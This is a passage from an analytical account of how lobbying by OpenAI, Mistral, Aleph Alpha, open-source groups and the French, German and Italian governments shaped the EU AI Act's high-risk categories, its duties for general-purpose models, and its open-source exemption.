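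Neither Parliament nor the final Act adopted the exemption OpenAI proposed, but both narrowed the definition of a substantial modification to changes that the provider had not planned for in its initial assessment. A company can therefore update a hate-speech filter without a new assessment if it planned for the update in the initial one. An unplanned fix can still trigger a new assessment, even if it is meant to improve safety. Safety changes can have side effects, which is a reason to be strict. For example, a filter that gets better at blocking slurs may also start blocking people who are reporting abuse. Under OpenAI's proposal, the provider would have made the first judgement about whether to expect such effects.

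### Narrower categories for hiring and education

OpenAI accepted that a system should be high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or is a primary input to them. It objected that the Commission's wording might also cover harmless uses. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write and edit job descriptions, which could count as "advertising vacancies". Helping a test writer draft new questions could count as "assessing students". OpenAI argued that in both cases a person reviewed the output and made the final choice. It proposed limiting the categories to uses with a material impact on someone's job or educational opportunities.

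| Text | Hiring systems on the high-risk list | Testing systems on the high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | For recruitment or selection, notably advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates | For assessing students and people taking admission tests |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2022 | To make decisions on people's suitability for employment, including their access to vacancies | For evaluating performance, including in admission tests |
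| Parliament, June 2023 | For recruitment or selection, notably placing targeted job advertisements, screening applications and evaluating candidates | For assessing students and people taking admission tests |
| Final Act, 2024 | For recruitment or selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates | For evaluating learning outcomes |

The change from "advertising vacancies" to "targeted job advertisements" helped OpenAI's customer, because the new wording concerns who sees an advertisement, not who writes it. But lawmakers did not accept the phrase "to make decisions" for hiring systems. That phrase would have let the seller of a tool that ranks candidates argue that the tool only advised a human recruiter. The education category grew from two entries in the Commission's draft to four in the final Act, including one for systems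 that detect cheating during tests.

Parliament's text came closer to OpenAI's "material impact" standard through a general exemption, under which a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The governments had wanted something similar. The Council's version of December 2022, one of the drafts compared in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

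### The Article 6(3) filter

The final version of this exemption is in Article 6(3) and is generally known as the filter. It covers listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To use it, a provider has to show that its system meets at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission explains with examples:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** A university's system might sort applications by the level of study, without judging the applicants.
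- **It improves the result of a completed human activity.** It might flag errors in a finished document.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A school might use it to notice that a teacher has suddenly begun marking more harshly. A person must properly review the finding before anyone changes a grade.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** It might index or translate the documents in an application file.

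A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, though it saves money by claiming it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the provider must document which condition applies and why, and show why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, under requirements that the Digital Omnibus simplifies. Parliament had proposed making providers notify an authority and wait for objections. They no longer have to, which is a considerable gain for companies, although authorities can still challenge the decision later.

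The Commission's draft guidelines discuss a job-description generator similar to the one in OpenAI's white paper. If a human recruiter supplies the tasks, qualifications and skills, and the system only turns them into a description, it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. The system is high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job, or if it also compares candidates' CVs with the description and recommends the suitable ones.

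The draft guidelines are stricter than OpenAI wanted. Its argument relied on a person checking the job description at the end, but under the guidelines a provider can't get an exemption just by requiring human involvement. The recruiter has to contribute at the start. The Commission worries that a job description can strongly affect who gets hired, and that a system drawing on past recruitment may repeat its biases. For example, if a model adds "ten years of uninterrupted experience" to an advertisement, it may rule out many parents before anyone applies, and a busy recruiter may well leave the line in. A product that writes a whole advertisement from a job title would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that only polishes a recruiter's finished description, without changing the requirements, would have a good claim to the exemption.

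Exam questions are an easier case. The guidelines exempt a tool that checks a teacher's finished exam for errors and ambiguous wording without changing its content or difficulty. They also exempt a tool that generates questions to help a teacher assess whether a student is ready for a particular level of education, because this is preparation for the assessment. The second tool is exempt even though it uses data about the student's earlier education and work. OpenAI's test writers would need no data about any student, so their tool would probably be exempt too, if it counts as evaluating learning outcomes at all. A tool that also marked the answers would be high-risk if the marks counted towards a final grade.

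### Altman's threat to leave Europe

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. The following week he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act, and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* dates the remark to 24 May. Two days later, after meeting European leaders, Altman tweeted that the company was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

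If this was a negotiating tactic, it came late and had little visible effect. Parliament's negotiators had already decided in April against treating general-purpose AI as high-risk in itself. On 14 June the full Parliament approved the text, which included duties for foundation models, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's legislative record.

The episode made the white paper look worse when TIME published it six days after the vote. Leufer complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety work, but refused when anyone proposed making that work a legal minimum. He summed up the white paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, said OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to mask its financial interest in weaker rules. Tech Policy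 Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* accuses the company of the same gap between its public proposals and its lobbying in 2026.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022. It said it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft at the time. It added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that the company still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

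The two positions are easier to reconcile than the critics allowed. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, while the white paper concerned GPT-3 and DALL·E, and a company can sensibly want lighter rules for those. Still, a licence is a heavier burden than the self-assessment that most high-risk systems face. Supporting a licensing scheme that no legislature has drafted is also easier than supporting a bill with known costs.

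"They got what they asked for," Chander said of the entry on text that passes as human-made, and on that point she was right. Leufer's complaint had a different outcome, because OpenAI had offered its monitoring and misuse prevention as reasons to exempt its systems, but Article 55 later made assessing and reducing risks compulsory for the most capable models. In July 2025 OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet those requirements.

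## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the French, German and Italian governments, 2023

In June 2023 Parliament adopted separate duties for foundation models, which would have applied to all of them, whatever their size or use. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg feared that the duties would hold them back as they tried to catch up with American companies. By November the French, German and Italian governments were making much the same argument and opposing binding rules for the models.

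### Parliament's duties and the executives' letter

Parliament put the duties in a new Article 28b, which The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints. The developer of a foundation model would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
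- keep the model adequately safe, predictable and secure throughout its life, and test this, for example with the help of independent experts
- limit the model's energy use and be able to measure it
- document the model for customers, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

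The open letter that René Obermann of Airbus helped start came out on 30 June, two weeks after Parliament's vote. The letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that safety testing before release, labelling of AI-generated content and a duty of care in developing models "must be enforced". But it called for the law to state only broad principles, and for a body of experts to work out the details in dialogue with industry and revise them as the technology changed.

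Mistral's three founders signed the letter, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the president of MEDEF, the main French employers' federation. Nobody from Aleph Alpha signed. Cédric O, who had helped to start the letter, signed as France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he was also a co-founding adviser to Mistral, but the list of signatories does not include that role.

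Parliament's co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache answered that "the aggressive lobby of a few" was hijacking serious companies. Krempl and Hahn's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* also quotes his claim that the draft required transparency and "Nothing else". The claim was wrong because the draft also required developers to reduce their models' risks, check the data for bias and run a quality management system.

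### Spain proposes tiers

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and looked for a text both sides could accept. Its October proposal had three tiers. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by the computing power used to train them, would have further duties, including testing by outside specialists. A third set of rules would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or private users.

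This arrangement seemed to favour the European companies, because the strictest rules would fall mainly on their American competitors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), a deal along these lines seemed likely after the trilogue of 24 October, and Parliament was ready to give up its plan to apply the same rules to every model. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted to give the Commission 18 months to write the definition, while Parliament wanted it in the Act itself. By 7 November Spain was proposing how to enforce the rules. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a plan to let the Commission investigate developers and demand access to their models.

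The large American companies disagreed about the tiers. Microsoft told governments in a paper dated 13 October that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, and compared the approach to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

### What the European companies asked for

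On the day of the October trilogue, Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms, Lengoo and Nyonic, issued a joint statement with the European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations. The statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), is more accommodating than the companies' reputation would suggest. They did not oppose tiers as such, but they rejected computing power as the test, arguing that it had no correlation with a model's capabilities. That goes too far, since developers buy so much computing power because it tends to produce more capable models. Their warning that lawmakers would constantly have to update any fixed threshold was more convincing.

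They then proposed what they called a possible middle ground. Every developer would document its model, training data, evaluations and known risks, test the model internally for weaknesses, and cooperate with the authorities. A developer that published the model and its risk documentation would have no further obligations. One that kept its model closed would also need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

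Aleph Alpha thus publicly accepted binding rules and, for closed models, outside checks. But in lobbying papers obtained by the German campaign group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models and not the models themselves, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The October statement may have been a fallback in case the company could not prevent tiers.

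Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, rejected regulation of models on principle. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduces, he called a foundation model an engine with no use of its own. He compared it to the programming language C: "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware." He argued that governments ban the malware instead, and that nothing about language models justified treating them differently.

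The comparison works well for deliberate misuse. If a criminal writes malware with Mistral's model, most people would blame the criminal first. It works less well for faults nobody intended. A program written in C does what its programmer wrote, whereas a language model comes with behaviour it learned from data its buyers have never seen. As critics had argued in 2022, every firm that builds on a flawed model has to find the same flaw for itself. The law professor Philipp Hacker makes an economic argument in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that correcting an error a thousand times in deployment is worse than dealing with it once at the source. Hacker had signed the executives' letter in June, so its signatories did not all want the same thing.

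The German AI Association (2023) had members on both sides of this problem, since some of the more than 400 companies it represented built models and many others built on them. In a statement of 30 November, it supported the three governments and opposed tiers based on computing power. It warned that "prohibitive costs" and forced disclosure of trade secrets would put European developers at a disadvantage, and said that copyright law already covered the use of training data.

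But the association wanted developers to be required to give their customers documentation that met a clearly defined list of minimum requirements. A firm building a high-risk product on a poorly documented model takes on legal risks that it cannot assess. It might give up on the product, or buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its legal costs. Few European start-ups could make that promise, so those selling models had a commercial reason to want some rules, which Mensch's comparison with C leaves out.

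### Access in Paris and Berlin

Both companies had unusually good access to their governments. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next, but he did not say which announcement.

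Mensch and O sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI with representatives of Google and Meta. O had called for more regulation in 2022, when he was secretary of state, and had said he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States. A year later he wrote that Parliament's provisions would in effect prohibit European language models, although the French presidency had drafted its own duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, at the end of his time in office.

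Corporate Europe Observatory calls O Mistral's main lobbyist and says he "has the ear of the French President". It adds that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. French senators criticised the conflict of interest. But Corporate Europe Observatory gives no instance of O lobbying a former colleague, so his personal part in changing the French position is an inference from his connections and public writing.

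The German contacts are better documented. Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat. Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI after meeting French and Italian officials and technology companies in October.

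Taylor Wessing says the governments changed course under pressure from these companies. The timing and the similar arguments make that plausible, but ministers also had their own reasons. In April, Habeck's ministry had recommended in an internal memo that it make itself "visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much press. Governments that wanted a national champion would probably have needed little persuading from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Italy joined France and Germany even though neither company is Italian.

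### The negotiations break down

On 9 November some members of the Council's telecommunications working party spoke against any regulation of foundation models. The next day the Council's negotiators had a technical meeting with Parliament's team. France and Germany now wanted the tiered approach withdrawn. Table.Media reported that Parliament's representatives walked out together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate. The meeting ended about two hours early.

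Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" as he left the room. By the following Wednesday he was back to even odds. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* covers a conference that week where Zenner and both co-rapporteurs spoke. Tudorache called foundation models the most difficult issue and said there were "strong forces at play".

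The timing favored the governments that were holding out. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December, Belgium would take over the presidency in January, and the European elections were in June. If Parliament refused to compromise, it might lose the whole law, including the bans and the rules for high-risk systems.

### Codes of conduct without sanctions

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative in a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lay in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and the division of those models into two tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

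The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it falls short. Developers would base the cards on existing industry practice, such as giving the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A new governance body could check the cards and help write guidelines. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public.

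The non-paper proposed no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could create a system of penalties, but only after an observation period of unspecified length and an impact assessment.

Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, thought the governments' proposal was only a declaration of "lofty ethical principles" with no external check. In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. The first criticism is a little unfair, since the governments did provide for a body that could check the model cards, and public exposure can hurt a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The second is harder to answer, because a developer could have published a thin model card for years without being fined. The proposal was also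 weaker than the one Aleph Alpha had signed in October, which required outside testing and audits of closed models.

The governments opposed tiers even though tiers would have spared their own companies the strictest rules. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only large providers had to follow the rules. This concern is reasonable, but it supports giving Mistral the same duties as OpenAI, as Parliament had proposed in June.

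### From the non-paper to the December deal

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All developers would have to write model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would have additional duties. Codes of practice would explain how to comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

Parliament's negotiators would accept codes only in addition to legal obligations. They wanted every developer to give its customers the technical information they needed, and binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. On 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress. Spain told Parliament it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break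 deadlock*. Amnesty International urged the three governments to stop delaying the law, while six industry groups, including BSA, asked for "co-regulation" and objected to new copyright requirements. A day later a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, moved further than it had said it would. In a paper to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November, it described the obligations as "very limited", but they were legally binding. They closely resembled Articles 53 and 55 of the final Act, except that every developer would have had to evaluate its model, not only developers of models that posed a systemic risk. Codes of practice became only a way to demonstrate compliance. The three governments' gains were the use of the word "codes" and a note that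 the preamble should mention model cards.

The final trilogue began on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early the next morning. They agreed on the whole Act during the night of 8 to 9 December. The table traces the main duties Parliament proposed through to the final law.

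| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information for customers | All models | Model card | All models, with an exemption for some open-source ones |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | Model card reports test results | Only models with systemic risk |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Left to the code of conduct | Only models with systemic risk |
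| Checking training data for bias | All models | Model card reports studies on bias | Developers document their checks |
| Energy | Limit and measure consumption | None | Developers document consumption |
| Quality management system | All models | None | None |
| Safeguards against illegal output | Generative models | None | No separate duty |
| Training content | Summary of copyrighted data, for generative models | None | Summary of all training content and a copyright policy, for all models |

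Most of the requirements Parliament wanted for every developer were either kept only for the top tier or dropped. Hacker called the remaining minimum standards "a tiger too toothless". In December 2023 he thought only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, had crossed the top tier's threshold of 10^25 computing operations.

The German AI Association and the American companies had all argued that copyright rules did not belong in the Act, but the final copyright duty is broader than the one in Parliament's version. The three governments also lost the two main points in their non-paper, because the Act has binding duties for all developers and a stricter tier for some.

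Mistral and Aleph Alpha were content with the final Act. Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line". They had gained a great deal compared with Parliament's text, but much less compared with Spain's October proposal, under which they would almost certainly also have been in the lightest tier. The Future Society lists six companies with models trained on at least 10^24 operations, a tenth of the final threshold, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha is among them. The main duty dropped between October and December was compulsory outside testing of the most capable models, and its removal mostly helped OpenAI and Google.

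### What compliance would have cost

The companies' central claim was that rules on models would make Europe uncompetitive. The Future Society, a think tank that favoured binding rules, tested the claim in December 2023 by estimating what Parliament's Article 28b would cost. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, its estimate has three parts:

- €362,500 for internal evaluations, assuming that five people work on them for three months at San Francisco salaries
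- about €101,000 for external evaluations, including the chance of failing and having to repeat one
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the roughly €61 million the think tank estimated a developer would need to invest in such a model. For GPT-4 the share falls to 0.22%, because investment grows much faster than compliance costs. Hacker rounded the higher figure to 1% of development costs and wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay it.

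The estimate is useful, but it fits OpenAI better than Mistral. Two-thirds of the €61 million is a year's staff pay, which the think tank derived from OpenAI's accounts and applied to models of every size. Mistral had about twenty employees. If a developer of that size spent €5 million on staff, and everything else stayed the same, compliance would be a little over 3% of the total. The duties in Parliament's text also applied to models of any size. If the same developer trained a model with a tenth of the computing power, the share would be roughly 10%. The think tank also counts the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for its next model or rent them instead.

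Even so, these figures do not support O's claim that the law would effectively ban European language models. Mistral raised €105 million in its first month, and a cost of €824,000 is less than 1% of that, though assigning five of twenty people to compliance for three months would certainly have hurt the company.

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) assessed the cost of a list of transparency requirements based on Parliament's text. They judged that most would have "minimal cost", because developers already record things like computing power and model size for their own purposes. They expected "some cost" for describing data sources, summarising the data and explaining how the developer had dealt with risks. The researchers left out lawyers' time and could not put a figure on the stricter duties for high-impact models. They asked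 companies that complained about costs to specify which requirements were so expensive.

The companies' own texts contain few such items. In the October statement, Aleph Alpha and its partners wrote that additional requirements would "significantly increase operating costs" and delay products, but gave no figures. Their stronger arguments concerned costs that neither estimate included. A start-up that has to wait for an external test may lose customers to a competitor. Trade secrets matter even more to a small developer, since it can't outspend a competitor that learns how it trained its model. After the deal, Mensch still insisted that the Act should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets.

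An earlier Stanford study, which Corporate Europe Observatory cites, found that developers rarely disclosed adequate information about their data and computing power. If this information was as easy to provide as the researchers thought, most developers were withholding it for other reasons, such as competition or the risk of copyright lawsuits. The main risk of transparency for them was probably what other people could do with the information, which a count of staff hours does not measure.

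### Microsoft's investment in Mistral

France kept resisting after the December deal and gave way only in February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors approved the final text. Later that month Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers.

For critics, Mistral's partnership with Microsoft undermined the argument that lighter rules would give Europe an independent AI industry. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had already been discussing the deal during the negotiations on the Act. He reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, as Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front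 for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

The timing justified those questions, but there is little evidence that Mistral was acting as a front for Microsoft. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft's €15 million investment was only a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first month. Mistral also needed to reach business customers, and Microsoft's cloud could help it do so. Microsoft's October paper accepted rules for the most capable models, including those of its partner OpenAI, whereas France opposed a separate tier for them. Google's position was closer to the French one.

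The critics had a stronger case about the promise of independence. French ministers had risked the whole Act partly to protect Mistral as a European alternative to the American companies, but within three months of the deal Mistral was relying on one of those companies for computing power and customers. In 2025 Mistral also joined other companies in asking the EU to pause the law, which Mensch had earlier called manageable.

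## The exemption for open-source models

Two days after the December 2023 deal, Mistral put the weights of a new language model, Mixtral 8x7B, online for anyone to download. People who have a model's weights can run it without relying on the company that trained it.

OpenAI controlled who used GPT-3 by keeping the weights on its own servers. A developer that publishes weights gives up this control. People can copy the model to their own computers, train it further and share the result. The developer often doesn't know who is using the model or for what, and can't recall it.

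Some legal duties are no harder for a developer that releases open-source models. It can describe how it trained and tested a model as well as OpenAI can. But it can't monitor all its users for misuse, as OpenAI had offered to do in 2022, or make them install a safety fix. Research groups that publish models for others to study and companies that publish them as part of their business both asked the EU to take account of this, but the two groups wanted different things.

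### What the research groups asked for

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models, sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* in April 2023, while members were still working on their version of the Act. It asked them to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services such as ChatGPT, and to match any duties to a model's actual risk. It also asked for public supercomputers on which European researchers could study large models. Most of the letter's supporters were academics, but they also included the German AI Association and a co-developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

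In June Parliament exempted open-source AI components from most of the Act, but did not extend the exemption to foundation models. Six organisations responded in July with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were LAION, Creative Commons, Open Future, the research group EleutherAI, and two companies that host other people's work, Hugging Face and Microsoft's GitHub. GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might treat open projects like commercial products.

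The six organisations explained which of Parliament's duties a volunteer project could not meet:

- A quality management system needs a final product to set standards for, and staff who know the law. Volunteer projects usually have neither.
- Independent auditors are expensive, and outside experts can already inspect an open model.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure the energy that training uses, and open projects usually train on someone else's cluster.
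- Developers would have had to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have been responsible.

Most of these problems come from developers being small and informal rather than from publishing weights. Meta publishes weights too, but it has lawyers, can pay auditors and runs its own data centres.

The organisations accepted some baseline duties rather than asking for a complete exemption. These covered risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and generative models, including Parliament's requirement for a summary of copyrighted training data. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold. But the baseline covered only models on the market or in service, and the organisations also wanted the law to say that sharing open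 components in a public repository did not count as either. A volunteer group might therefore have had no duties, depending on how the law defined a component.

In October the Commission suggested a similar two-tier division. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) points out the resemblance to the July proposal. Spain and Microsoft also supported tiers that month, so the research groups can't claim much credit.

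### What the companies asked for

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, wanted a much broader exemption. In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, it drafted amendments that would have treated sharing an open model as putting it on the market only if the sharing was part of a commercial activity. Even then, the developer would only have had to make its best efforts to follow general principles such as fairness and safety. Parliament's specific duties would have applied only to models used in, or intended for, high-risk systems.

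Stability AI presented this as help for "everyday developers and independent researchers", but it would also have helped Stability AI. A company that released an image generator for artists could have avoided having to summarise its copyrighted training data, a requirement the six organisations had accepted.

The company had a better case on fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for a particular task. It argued that a researcher who shares a fine-tuned model should not have the same duties as the company that released the original. The Commission later agreed. According to its *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and new training data.

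Mistral had less need for a special rule for open weights. If lawmakers had accepted Mensch's argument that a model is like a programming language, they would have exempted both open and closed models, and Mistral went on to sell both.

Meta had more to gain from an exemption, because it published the weights of its Llama models but restricted what people could do with them. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, it signed an open letter to the EU about open-source models and models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. In GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute noted that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign. He was confused because the signatories complained that EU rules were inconsistent but did not say how.

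### What the exemption covers

During the trilogues in November 2023, as France and Germany were resisting rules for foundation models, Spain proposed abolishing exemptions for open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. RCG, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, made a narrower request. Its position paper *AI Act Trilogue* asked that providers of the most advanced models comply with the rules whatever licence they used.

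The final Act is close to RCG's position. Under Article 53(2), a provider qualifies for the exemption if its licence is free and open-source and lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54 exempts foreign providers, on the same terms, from having to appoint a representative in the EU.

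| Duty | Open model that qualifies | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is foreign, Article 54 | No | Yes |
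| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, Article 55 | No | Yes |

Lawmakers gave their reasons in Recital 104 of the Act. Open release already makes a model fairly transparent, so its provider can skip some of the paperwork. But the weights reveal little about what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the last two duties in Article 53(1) still apply. Lawmakers also did not think transparency was enough to exempt a model with systemic risk, such as one that could help someone make a weapon.

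The exemption gives open-source developers limited relief. Negotiators had already dropped most of the duties Parliament proposed for ordinary models, so the exemption mainly spares these developers documentation, which the six organisations had called necessary for any successful open-source project.

The training data summary, one of the remaining duties, is also easier for some research groups than for companies. EleutherAI and LAION publish whole datasets, so a summary reveals nothing new. For Meta and Mistral, it is the most sensitive document that Article 53 requires, because they do not want competitors to know how they train their models. The copyright policy may be harder for volunteers, who have to find and respect rightsholders' opt-outs.

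A twenty-person firm that builds a CV-screening tool on an open model can test the model on its own computers, retrain it and keep applicants' data in-house. It also gets published information about what the model can do, what its limits are and how to integrate it. But it has no right to the fuller documentation that the provider of a closed model would have to give it, including how the provider selected and cleaned the training data.

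### Which licences count as open source

The articles of the Act leave room for argument about what makes a licence "free and open-source". Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, discusses a theory that Meta called Llama "open source" partly because of the exemption. The theory is plausible but unproven, and Meta could also have chosen the term because it is good marketing.

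On 10 April 2025, 31 members of Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, asked the Commission to rule that Llama does not qualify for the exemption. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, hosts their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025). The members objected that Meta prohibits the use of Llama to train other AI systems and requires anyone who builds a highly successful system on it to negotiate a special licence. They argued that such models are free "only … until a business wants to compete with them".

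The Commission took the same view of user limits in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Under the guidelines, anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying, though the provider may verify users for security reasons. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model, but it may require them to credit the developer and to share modified versions on similar terms.

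A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or adds restrictions once a product reaches a certain number of users. The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for example by charging businesses or by offering the model only on a website with advertising. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version as long as the open model remains free and usable without them.

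Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, lets people use, alter and sell a model if they keep the required notices. A developer that releases a model under it and publishes the necessary information has a clear claim to the exemption. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B under this licence. The exemption applies to each model separately, so if Mistral gives away one model and sells access to a closed one, it must still provide full documentation for the closed model.

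A licence like Llama's does not qualify for the exemption because of its condition on highly successful products. Its ban on training other AI systems would probably disqualify it too, since the ban restricts use to limit competition. Meta would therefore have to meet all four Article 53 duties for a general-purpose model under such a licence, even though anyone could download the model. The model could qualify if Meta removed those conditions, unless it posed a systemic risk.

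It is harder to decide whether a licence qualifies for the exemption when it restricts use to prevent harm. BLOOM, a multilingual model developed through the BigScience research project, has a "responsible AI" licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a licence may contain specific terms against uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must also be proportionate and non-discriminatory, so BLOOM's licence might qualify if its list of forbidden uses is narrow enough.

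In a forum post, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an employee of the Open Source Initiative argues against such terms. They see little sense in repeating the law in every licence, and consider usage policies nearly unenforceable when people run a model on their own computers. They also write that, in an earlier job with the EU, they were responsible for creating the Act's open-source exemption.

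The 31 members of Parliament got only part of what they wanted. They had also complained that companies withheld information about training data, but the guidelines let a developer qualify for the exemption without publishing its data. Their letter may not have decided the question of user limits, because the Act's preamble already required that people be able to "freely" use and redistribute an open model. The guidelines are not binding, so Meta could still ask a court to read the Act differently.

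### Safety and outside scrutiny

Philipp Hacker thought the exemption went too far. Days after the December deal, he warned on Verfassungsblog that people who download a model can remove its safeguards quite easily, and sometimes do so inadvertently. They could then use a powerful model to write malware or help terrorists. Hacker wanted to prohibit the full open release of models above a certain level of performance until developers better understood how to build safety into the models themselves. Users would access these models through the developer's servers, where the developer could monitor them, and approved researchers could test the models independently.

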